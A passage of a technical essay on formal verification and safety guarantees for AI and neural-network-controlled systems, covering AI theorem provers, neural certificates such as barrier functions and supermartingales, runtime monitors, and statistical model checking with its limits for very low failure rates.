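Tegmark also said that success on the last task had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score, and the comparable later figure is 89%. Most tasks had solutions of under 100 lines. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

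These figures are now out of date. In Bursuc's study, the best model solved about 15% of the Lean tasks in the VERINA collection. A year later, EasyProver settled all 189 VERINA tasks by proof or refutation, although it didn't have to write the programs. It also settled 597 of 600 proof tasks from industrial verification. Specialised provers in an earlier study had solved at most 3% of those tasks.

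Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. They had an AI write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, translated these into Lean, and generated statements about them. The translated programs contain details that a mathematician would ignore, such as numbers that overflow if they exceed 32 bits, and a proof has to show that none of them ever causes an error. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 such statements within half an hour each. It proved 31% of the statements that spelled out a program's full contract. Longer runs would presumably settle more, and some of the unproved statements may be false.

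AI provers have started to verify real software, which is bigger than a puzzle solution. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input could cause a crash. On the position paper's scale, this takes the same property from level 4 or 5 to at least level 9. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). The guarantees cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they hold for a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according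 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so a proof that listed them all would be infeasible. Claude's proofs took about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are long, but their length grows with the code rather than the number of inputs, because a loop that safely handles one byte handles the next in the same way.

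As proofs become easier to get, what they prove matters more. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude to rerun a published method for writing verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no postcondition, which states what a correct result is. The verifier had therefore mostly confirmed that the programs terminate and are well formed. The team's own method always ties the proof to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling.

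### Does every safe system have a proof?

AI can supply the effort needed to find a safety proof, but only if a proof exists. Omohundro infers from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system has one, but the theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The usual axioms for whole numbers are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of structures that contain extra, infinitely large numbers. "This controller never opens the valve" is a statement about all time steps. It can be true at every ordinary time step but false at an extra one in one of these structures, in which case the axioms don't prove it.

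Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives an example. A controller could work through all possible proofs from a set of axioms, one after another, and open a valve only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Stronger axioms would allow a proof, but a new controller that searches the stronger axioms for contradictions would raise the same problem.

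Such a controller needs unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finitely many states. If a real controller is safe, a proof always exists, because one could list every state it can reach and check that none is unsafe. But a controller with just 100 bytes of memory can have 2⁸⁰⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write down that list.

There may be no shorter proof either. As the previous section noted, some safe ReLU networks have no short proof of safety unless NP equals coNP. This holds for any proof language with a fast checker, so neither a more intelligent prover nor a better language can remove the limit. Short proofs for every safe program that runs for many steps would imply that NP equals PSPACE, which seems even less likely. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount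 of time.

Omohundro also argues, more practically, that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. If engineers designed a system to be safe, they had reasons to think it would be, and a formal version of those reasons is a proof of manageable length. The systems without short proofs may therefore be ones that nobody would build on purpose. This fits conventional software quite well, since programmers divide programs into functions that a prover can handle one at a time. That division is a large part of why 33 lines per instruction is enough.

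Splitting a proof into parts works badly for trained neural networks. Nobody designed the weights, and each output can depend on nearly all of them. If the network also steers a physical process, small deviations in one variable affect all the others, so there may be no natural way to divide the problem. Gross and colleagues met a version of this difficulty even in a one-layer transformer, where the unexplained remainder of the network lowered the accuracy their compact proofs could guarantee. AI provers could still help a lot by searching for the decompositions and assume–guarantee contracts that engineers find hard to write, but only if the network has such structure.

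Tegmark would avoid the problem by not deploying the network. He says that if Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write it down so that we could verify it, rather than put him at the controls. Neural networks should likewise export what they have learned as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark admits that people can do this with only a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence, but offers no evidence for this in his talk. Tasks like recognising a pedestrian also have no specification to verify the exported code against.

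### ARIA's change of course

ARIA rebuilt its Safeguarded AI programme because of the speed of AI progress. In November 2025 it withdrew £18 million meant for a team that would have developed specialised AI for the programme's proof tools, and put the money into the toolkit for modelling and proof instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would "come online soon by default", and that the programme would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway. The results of 2026 suggest that he was right about the provers, since EasyProver uses a general-purpose model with no extra training.

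ARIA then also cancelled its planned call for applications that control physical systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, the original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general chat access, on the assumption that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false, so it sees protecting the systems that such models could attack as more urgent. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

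Cybersecurity is also where proofs have the best record. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

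ARIA did not cite failed proofs about physical systems as a reason for its change. But the change means that the programme will first show what AI provers can do for software, and evidence on neural networks that control physical machinery will come later, if at all. Few other tests involve physical systems. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. A commenter who called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would design one by the end of 2026.

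Ammann herself expects proofs to be out of reach in some cases. She writes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and the same goes for some complex concurrent software. For such cases she proposes neural certificates, where a network is trained to represent a suitable function instead of someone deriving it by hand. This keeps the division between untrusted search and trusted checking, but the checker now has to confirm that a neural network meets certain conditions in every state, a kind of problem that became infeasible beyond a handful of variables.

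## Neural certificates that are fully checked

The neural certificates that Ammann proposes for power grids are based on an old idea from physics. A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and one can prove this without computing its path, because friction lowers the ball's energy for as long as it moves and the bottom is the only place where it can stay still. For a power grid or a robot, there may be no known quantity that behaves like this energy, but a neural network can learn one from examples.

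In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) divides a neural proof into a *proof rule* and a certificate. The rule is a theorem of the form "if a function with these properties exists, the system is safe", which people prove once, by hand. The certificate is a particular function with those properties, and each new system needs its own.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

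A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at a resting point, such as a grid's normal frequency. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) gives the standard conditions. The function V must be zero at the resting point, and everywhere else it must be positive and fall as the system moves. For the cart on a windless day, V(x) = x² meets these conditions, because the cart halves its distance from the centre line each second and V drops to a quarter of its value. A system that starts in a region where V is at most β stays there, because leaving would require V to rise. V falls everywhere in that region except at the resting point, so the system settles there.

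The argument requires the conditions to hold throughout that region. A verifier usually checks a bounded set of states, and a system that starts near the edge of this set may leave it while V is still falling. A Lyapunov function alone therefore proves only that the system recovers from some disturbances, possibly tiny ones. To cover a given set of starting states, the developer must also find a β for which the region contains all of them and lies inside the checked set.

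A *barrier function* B proves that a system never becomes unsafe. B must be zero or less in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. To reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. Elsewhere, B may rise or fall freely.

A system that moves in steps could jump across the border. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stronger condition. From every safe state, the next value of B must be at most λB, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If B is zero or less now, it will then be zero or less at every later step. The one-line proof about the cart has this form, with B(x) = |x| − 10 and λ = ½. If gusts are at most five metres, the next value of B is at most |x|/2 +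 5 − 10, which equals ½B(x).

Much recent work concerns *control* barrier functions, which have a weaker third condition. It requires only that, in every state, at least one available command keeps B on the safe side. This proves that a safe command always exists, but the installed controller may choose a different one. The operator therefore still needs a filter that replaces any command that would not keep B on the safe side.

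Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) note in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that every safe system that moves in steps has a barrier function B. For example, B can equal −1 in every state the system can reach and 1 in all others. But writing it down requires knowing which states the system can reach, which was the original problem. In practice, a certificate has to be simple enough for a network to represent and for a verifier to check.

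### Supermartingales

If gusts are random and can be arbitrarily strong, the cart has no barrier function, because a single gust could carry it out of the region from anywhere. One can then require only that a suitable quantity falls on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version for systems that must reach a target without entering an unsafe state. To certify a success probability of at least 99.9%, a *reach-avoid supermartingale* V must never be negative, and must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. In every state outside the target where V is at most 1,000, the expected value of V must also fall by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at the next step. For a general success probability p, 1/(1 − p) replaces 1,000.

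The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who enters a casino with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. Her chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, because otherwise her expected holdings would exceed the £1 she came with. V behaves like her money. It falls by at least ε per step on average and can't drop below zero, so with probability 1 the run ends either in the target or with V at 1,000 or more. The second outcome has a probability of at most 0.1%. Since V is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, the system reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 99.9%, however long it takes. This bound is proved without sampling, so it has no confidence level attached.

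### How the bound depends on the certificate

The same theorem about gamblers gives a bound for the cart. Suppose the gusts follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1, so that about two thirds of them push the cart by less than a metre. The cart starts within one metre of the centre line, drives for ten seconds, and is unsafe once it is ten metres from that line. The time limit matters because an enormous gust is certain to come eventually.

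Let B be any function that is never negative and is at least 1 in the unsafe states, and let c be the most that its expected value can rise in one second. The sum B(x) + c(10 − t), where t is the time in seconds, is a supermartingale because its first term rises by at most c per second on average and its second term falls by c per second. The chance that the sum reaches 1 during the trip is at most its starting value, so the probability of failure is at most the starting value of B plus 10c.

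The simplest candidate is B(x) = x²/100. The next position is x/2 + w, and its square has expected value x²/4 + 1. The expected next value of B is therefore B/4 + 0.01, which is never more than 0.01 above B. Since B starts at no more than 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 10 × 0.01, or 11%.

A steeper function does far better. Let B(x) = exp(0.25(x² − 100)), which again equals 1 at ten metres. For a Gaussian gust, the expected value of exp(0.25(x/2 + w)²) is √2 · exp(x²/8). With y = exp(x²/8), the current value of B is e⁻²⁵ · y² and its expected next value is e⁻²⁵ · √2 · y, so the expected rise is e⁻²⁵(√2 · y − y²). Since y is at least 1, the rise is largest at y = 1, on the centre line, where it equals 0.414 · e⁻²⁵, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹². The starting value is at most e^(−24.75), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

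| Certificate | Highest starting value | Highest expected rise per second | Bound for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| exp(0.25(x² − 100)) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹² | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| exp(0.35(x² − 100)) | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

All three bounds are sound and describe the same cart in the same world model. This system is simple enough that one can add up the Gaussian tails directly, which puts the true probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A regulator who saw only the first certificate would think the cart might fail on one trip in nine. A high bound can therefore mean that the system is dangerous or merely that nobody has found a good certificate.

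If we make the certificate steeper by raising 0.35 to 0.5, the expected next value becomes infinite and the certificate proves nothing. Simulation wouldn't reveal this, because the average over any finite number of simulated gusts is finite.

The low bounds also depend on more of the world model. The calculation for x²/100 used only the mean and variance of the gusts, so its 11% bound holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance. The other two bounds rely on the Gaussian's thin tails and may be far too low if real gusts have the same variance but more frequent extremes.

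A better theorem can also lower the bound. If V is at least r times as high in the unsafe states as in the starting states, the gambler's argument caps the risk at 1/r. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves a rule that multiplies this cap by a factor of at most 1.

### The learner–verifier loop

For a realistic system, nobody can guess the right formula, so developers use two programs, a learner and a verifier, to search for it together. Suppose gusts never exceed four metres and the learner looks for a barrier function of the form |x| − k, starting with k = 3. The verifier searches for a position within three metres and a gust within four that together take the cart beyond three metres. It finds that a four-metre gust takes the cart from x = 3 to 5.5. The learner adds this case to its training data and tries k = 7, but the strongest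 gust takes the cart from x = 7 to 7.5. With k = 9, the cart gets no further than 8.5, so the verifier finds no counterexample and the loop ends with a proof.

With a neural certificate, the learner adjusts all the weights of a network instead of the single number k. Edwards and colleagues built a tool, Fossil 2.0, that works as follows.

1. The learner samples states from the starting region, the unsafe region and the whole state space. It trains the network to minimise a penalty for every sample that breaks a condition. States where B is exactly zero are too rare to sample, so it uses a thin band around them. If the system has no controller yet, the learner trains one at the same time.
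2. A translator turns the network into a formula and rounds its coefficients. It does so before the check, so that the proof applies to the rounded version.
3. The verifier searches for a state that breaks a condition. Fossil uses an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula. If a sound solver reports that no state breaks the conditions, none does.
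4. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds a cloud of random points around it to the training data, since nearby states probably break the condition too. It also follows the slope of the function from the counterexample to states where the violation is worse. The learner then trains again.

Other verifiers replace the SMT solver with interval bounds, or with linear bounds and branch-and-bound. Some instead check a grid of points and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. For a supermartingale, the verifier must also bound an average over the random disturbances, which takes more computation.

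The learner needs no guarantee. If it trains badly or on unrepresentative samples, the worst outcome is that the loop never ends. An AI prover and a proof checker split the work in the same way, but there the search is the slow part. Lean's kernel checks a library of 2.5 million lines in under two minutes, while finding those proofs took years. With neural certificates, the check can be slower than the search. On one of Fossil's test problems, with three state variables, the learner took 0.03 seconds on average and the verifier took 39. The guarantee comes from an exhaustive check, which again takes exponential time. An auditor who receives only the network has to repeat that check, so a neural certificate often saves the auditor little work.

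### What exhaustive checks have handled

Edwards and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 ten times on each of 26 problems. The loop succeeded in at least seven of ten runs on every problem but one, where it succeeded in five, and the average time was always under a minute. But nearly all the systems had two or three state variables, and no layer of a certificate had more than 16 neurons. The largest system had eight variables, and its certificate was a linear function, which is about the easiest kind to check. The team says SMT solvers generally do not scale well to higher dimensions.

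Linear bounds can handle larger networks. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which generalize triangles to any dimension. In each simplex, they put linear upper and lower bounds on the certificate, its slope and the system's motion. If the bounds leave a simplex undecided, the program splits it in two by bisecting its longest edge, as in branch-and-bound. The table compares the method with the SMT solver dReal on the same networks.

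| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The team achieved these large speedups on an ordinary graphics card from 2016. The network in the fourth row has about 66,000 parameters, many times more than the certificates in the VNN-COMP benchmark. But a faster method for networks must still cover the state space. The network in the last row has the same hidden layers as the one in the first, yet its check took about 2,000 times as many regions. States where the conditions hold only narrowly need the finest subdivision, so the amount of computation depends heavily on how much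 slack the certificate has.

### Monotone systems with thousands of variables

Alavi and colleagues certified a system with 13,659 state variables in 13 minutes. They avoided exponential growth in computation by assuming that the system is monotone. Many traffic models are monotone, meaning that more cars on the road now never leads to fewer cars later.

They also restrict the certificate B to functions that never decrease when a variable increases. Suppose the system must stay where B is at most δ. If B exceeds δ at the lowest corner of a box of states, it exceeds δ throughout the box, so the verifier can skip that box. Otherwise, the verifier simulates one step from the highest corner. If B is at most δ after that step, it is also at most δ after one step from any other state in the box. The verifier therefore checks at most two corners per box, regardless of the box's size or number of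 variables.

The team tested the method on models of traffic, coupled oscillators, population dynamics and protein production. A traffic network with 1,000 variables took nine minutes, and a protein model of the same size took almost four hours. On the population model, Fossil 2.0 succeeded with two variables but did not converge within 12 hours with three or more.

In each of these cases, the reported number of simulator queries equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of variables and K is the number of consecutive steps that the certificate's condition covers. K was 2 for the 13,659-variable network and 50,000 for the traffic network. These cases were apparently manageable because a few extreme runs bounded all the others. A few runs aren't always enough, even in low dimensions. A two-variable traffic example with K = 1 needed 103,000 boxes. The theorem that the number of queries grows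 only in proportion to n assumes that the number of boxes doesn't grow with n.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the method does not check. The method treats the system as a black box, so the developer has to know from physics or design that the system is monotone. If it isn't, the certificate proves nothing. Raising any variable of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe. "Too many cars on any stretch of road" meets this condition, but "too close to another aircraft" generally doesn't. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one. However, the larger system may allow behaviour that the original doesn't, so the check can fail even when the original is safe.

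### Checking only part of the state space

A satellite approaching another visits only a tiny part of its state space, so an exhaustive check mostly covers states it will never enter. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate during the flight instead. Ten times per second, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set horizon. This requires no information about the controller except the limits on its thrust. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the border that the satellite could reach. If a condition fails there, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as a backup controller.

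The satellite has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. A full check took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. The check did not finish within two hours for a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

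A pass from the monitor is a weaker result than a pass from a full check. The team ran the monitor on a 16-layer certificate that a full check had already shown to be invalid. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The passes at four seconds were consistent with the full check, because an invalid certificate can still be correct in the states that the satellite is about to visit. But each pass covered only the next four seconds, so these passes could not justify approving the certificate before launch.

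The safety of the whole system then depends on the fallback, which needs its own proof. Henzinger and colleagues concede that the fallback may react too late if the satellite is already close to the border. Their soundness theorem also requires every check to finish before the next observation, and an average time of 16 milliseconds doesn't show that every check does. The prediction of reachable states also relies on the world model, so the model needs monitoring too, even if the certificate's monitor is accurate.

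Lv and colleagues repair certificates that became invalid when the surroundings changed. A mining vehicle, for example, may encounter a new obstacle on a route it has driven for months. Their program draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the certificate and controller outside it unchanged. Inside the box, it reuses all but the last layer of an earlier certificate network. With those layers fixed, the barrier conditions become linear inequalities in the last layer's weights, which a standard algorithm can solve quickly. If the inequalities have no solution, the program also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both the certificate and the controller within the box. It then checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the vehicle can cross the edge of the box.

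The team tested this on four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car climbing a hill, and added five obstacles to each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and the later repairs in the paper's main results took 11 to 86 seconds. The team reports that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining from scratch, but this average covers only three cases, with factors of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In the other cases, retraining did not finish within two hours. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16% less reward on average than the original ones. Even an 11-second repair is too slow for a vehicle that is about to hit something, so the vehicle would have to stop first or have another safeguard.

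Checking only a small region can make a check feasible, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the earlier grid example with 12 variables, a box with sides a tenth as long would reduce the count from 2.4 × 10²⁰ points to 5¹², or about 244 million. With 24 variables, a box of that size would need 6 × 10¹⁶ points. Henzinger and colleagues argue that checking along a single path avoids exponential growth, but that requires knowing the path in advance. Their monitor has to check a region around the path because the controller's future commands are unknown.

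### Rounding errors and unfinished searches

A check can look exhaustive and still allow small violations. Edwards and colleagues describe older methods, which use numerical optimisation to find polynomial certificates, as "numerically sensitive and generally unsound". An optimiser typically stops when the conditions hold to within a small tolerance, so the certificate it finds may violate a condition slightly, and even a violation of a billionth means the certificate is not a proof.

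Rounding matters most when the claimed risk is very low. In the second certificate for the cart, the expected rise was 5.8 × 10⁻¹² per second. Neural networks often compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If a network gets its output by adding and subtracting numbers of around 1, the rounding error is around 10⁻⁷, more than 10,000 times the rise the verifier has to measure. A sound verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, but here its bounds would be too loose to be useful. Having the network represent the logarithm of the certificate avoids most of this problem.

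The controller also rounds its calculations, so a proof from an SMT solver that reasons about exact real numbers applies to an ideal controller and may not hold for the installed one. For the cart with four-metre gusts, both k = 8 and k = 9 give valid barrier functions in exact arithmetic. With k = 8, the strongest gust takes the cart exactly to the border, so a steering error of a nanometre invalidates the proof. Tiny steering errors are harmless with k = 9 because the cart stays at least half a metre inside the border.

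Some verifiers deliberately leave out states. When Fossil uses dReal to check a Lyapunov function, it skips a very small region around the resting point, where the solver has trouble. The check therefore guarantees that the system gets close to the resting point, but not what it does there. dReal can also report counterexamples that only nearly break a condition. These can make it repeatedly reject a valid certificate, but never accept an invalid one, so if the loop fails, the developer learns nothing about whether the system is safe.

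A check that runs out of time isn't evidence of safety either. Two hours of checking had produced no verdict on the satellite certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor later found states that violated the certificate's conditions in 164 of 323 runs with a 20-second lookahead. A developer who treats a long search without counterexamples as a pass has in effect tested the certificate on a sample of states. Because the states in an unfinished search aren't chosen at random, the result doesn't even support a PAC guarantee.

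## Failure bounds from sampled runs

If a developer chooses test cases at random, a few hundred can be enough for a PAC guarantee, however many variables the system has. *Statistical model checking* applies this idea to whole runs. A program draws the starting state and every disturbance from the probabilities in the world model, simulates the system until the run ends, and records whether it violated the specification. After many runs, the program uses the number of violations to calculate how high the probability of failure could plausibly be. The method needs a simulator but no knowledge of the system's inner workings, so it works the same way for a neural network as for any other controller.

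### One yes or no per run

The 0.1% bound on the cart's failure probability, based on 3,000 clean trips, follows from a general formula. If a run fails with probability p, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n. Raising the confidence to 99.9% replaces the 3 with 6.9, so the same bound requires only about 2.3 times as many clean runs. A single failure among the n runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

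A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test. To have a 95% chance of completing it with no failures, a system needs a true failure probability of about 1/58 of the bound the developer wants to claim.

If failures are common, the developer may prefer to estimate their probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate in n runs exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²), and the same bound applies to falling short by ε or more. To limit the chance of either error to δ, the developer needs n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes 38,005 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against this formula because it requires more runs than necessary. For the same margin at 95% confidence, it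 requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, never needs more than 9,701.

Neither formula contains the number of state variables, because each run, however complicated, produces one yes or no, and the verifier estimates only how often the answer is yes. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. A sampler can leave parts of the state space unchecked if runs rarely enter them, whereas a grid-based verifier must cover all of it.

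### A drone with twelve state variables

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies the method to neural controllers for a pole-balancing cart with four state variables and a drone with twelve. In both cases, it requires 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation. By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a violation are enough for either system, whereas the grid for twelve variables in the earlier example had 2.4 × 10²⁰ points.

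Training began with a small ellipsoid of starting states, in which a linear controller is provably safe if a simplified model of the system is correct. The program trained a network on scenarios from this region and tested it on fresh ones. If any failed, it added them to the training set, retrained the network and restarted the test from zero. If none failed, it stretched the ellipsoid along one axis and repeated the process. By volume, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the first for the pole and 224 times as large for the drone. The axes grew by an average factor of about 1.57 in both cases, but the drone's region grew more in volume because it has more dimensions.

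Networks trained with standard reinforcement learning failed the same check, violating the constraints in about 2.5% to 20% of scenarios with the pole and 5% to 54% with the drone. On a real drone in front of a powerful fan, the most robust of the verified networks completed its course, while the linear controller with the mathematical certificate failed. But networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical check on the small region, could not complete the course in a more detailed simulator. The check had covered only the simulator it used and the starting states it sampled.

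Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 unsafe controllers, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests fixes this and only doubles the number of runs in each. If the number of tests isn't fixed in advance, the developer can give each new batch a fixed fraction of the remaining error, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) do in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. Curcio's loop tests many candidates, but its 99% confidence applies to each test separately.

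The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the system, but some systems take much longer to run than others. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), statistical model checking of a simulated population needed 20 runs, which took about two seconds in total. When a language model controlled one member, 20 runs took 8,917 seconds. At that speed, the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to exclude a failure probability of 0.1% would take more than two weeks.

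### Intervals that are too narrow

Some statistical model checkers report more confidence than their methods justify. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of these tools. Of the ten that can automatically determine how many runs are needed to estimate a probability, only two used a provably sound method. MultiVeStA, the tool in the population study, was not one of them. The textbook formula for a confidence interval is especially bad for safety because it gives an interval of zero width when no run fails, so a developer who trusted it could certify a system as perfect after three successful runs.

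Sampling is less reliable when the specification limits average harm instead of the probability of failure. In one example from Budde and colleagues, the entire average comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000. A nominal 95% interval based on 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because in the other cases none of the 500 runs produced that outcome. If the harm has no known upper limit, no number of runs gives a sound upper bound on its average, since a rarer and larger loss could always remain unseen.

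Sampled runs are also finite. Trips of 1,000 seconds without a failure don't rule out a fault that appears after an hour, whereas a valid barrier function covers all time.

### What very low failure rates cost

| Failure probability | Clean runs to exclude it at 95% confidence | Time if each run lasts an hour | Runs to estimate a probability to within this margin (Hoeffding, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
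| 10⁻² | 299 | 12 days | 18,445 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4 months | 1.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 1.8 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

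They also examined a popular shortcut, extrapolating from how much each bug fix improves a program. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts without any opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of operation without failure. An engineer who gives a system even odds of surviving a million hours after testing it for only 1,000 hours must have been almost that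 confident before the test.

Simulation greatly relaxes this limit. If 10,000 computers each simulate a system at 1,000 times its real speed, they cover three billion hours in under two weeks. Matching the cart's sound bound of 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ would take 40 billion failure-free trips, which a computer that simulates a billion steps per second could run in about seven minutes. The simulator may still be inaccurate about events that rare. The language-model simulation is also too slow, since three billion runs would take its computer about 42,000 years.

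The limit also matters less for systems that fail often. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that neural network failures are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. They propose statistical guarantees based on an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each input in actual use. A few hundred or a few thousand tests can then show whether a network's failure rate is closer to 10% or 0.1%, which is useful to know even if neither rate would be acceptable in an airliner.

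### Multiplying small probabilities

If testing can show only that individual parts are moderately reliable, combining several of them might make a more reliable system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two redundant components with failure rates of at most 1/n have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if they fail independently. They suggest using several models to detect malicious inputs. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss only 0.01% if their failures were independent, but still 1% if they missed the same attacks.

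Software versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test of the combined system without any failures doesn't show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

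*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds on the failure rates of an agent's tools, such as a program that removes personal data. It distinguishes tools whose repeated failures are independent from those whose failures are correlated, then verifies the agent by computing the worst case that these bounds and correlations allow.

### How aviation handles software

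Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system at this limit would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They note that the requirement excludes software faults. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a circuit wears out, but software fails because of design errors that are present from the start.

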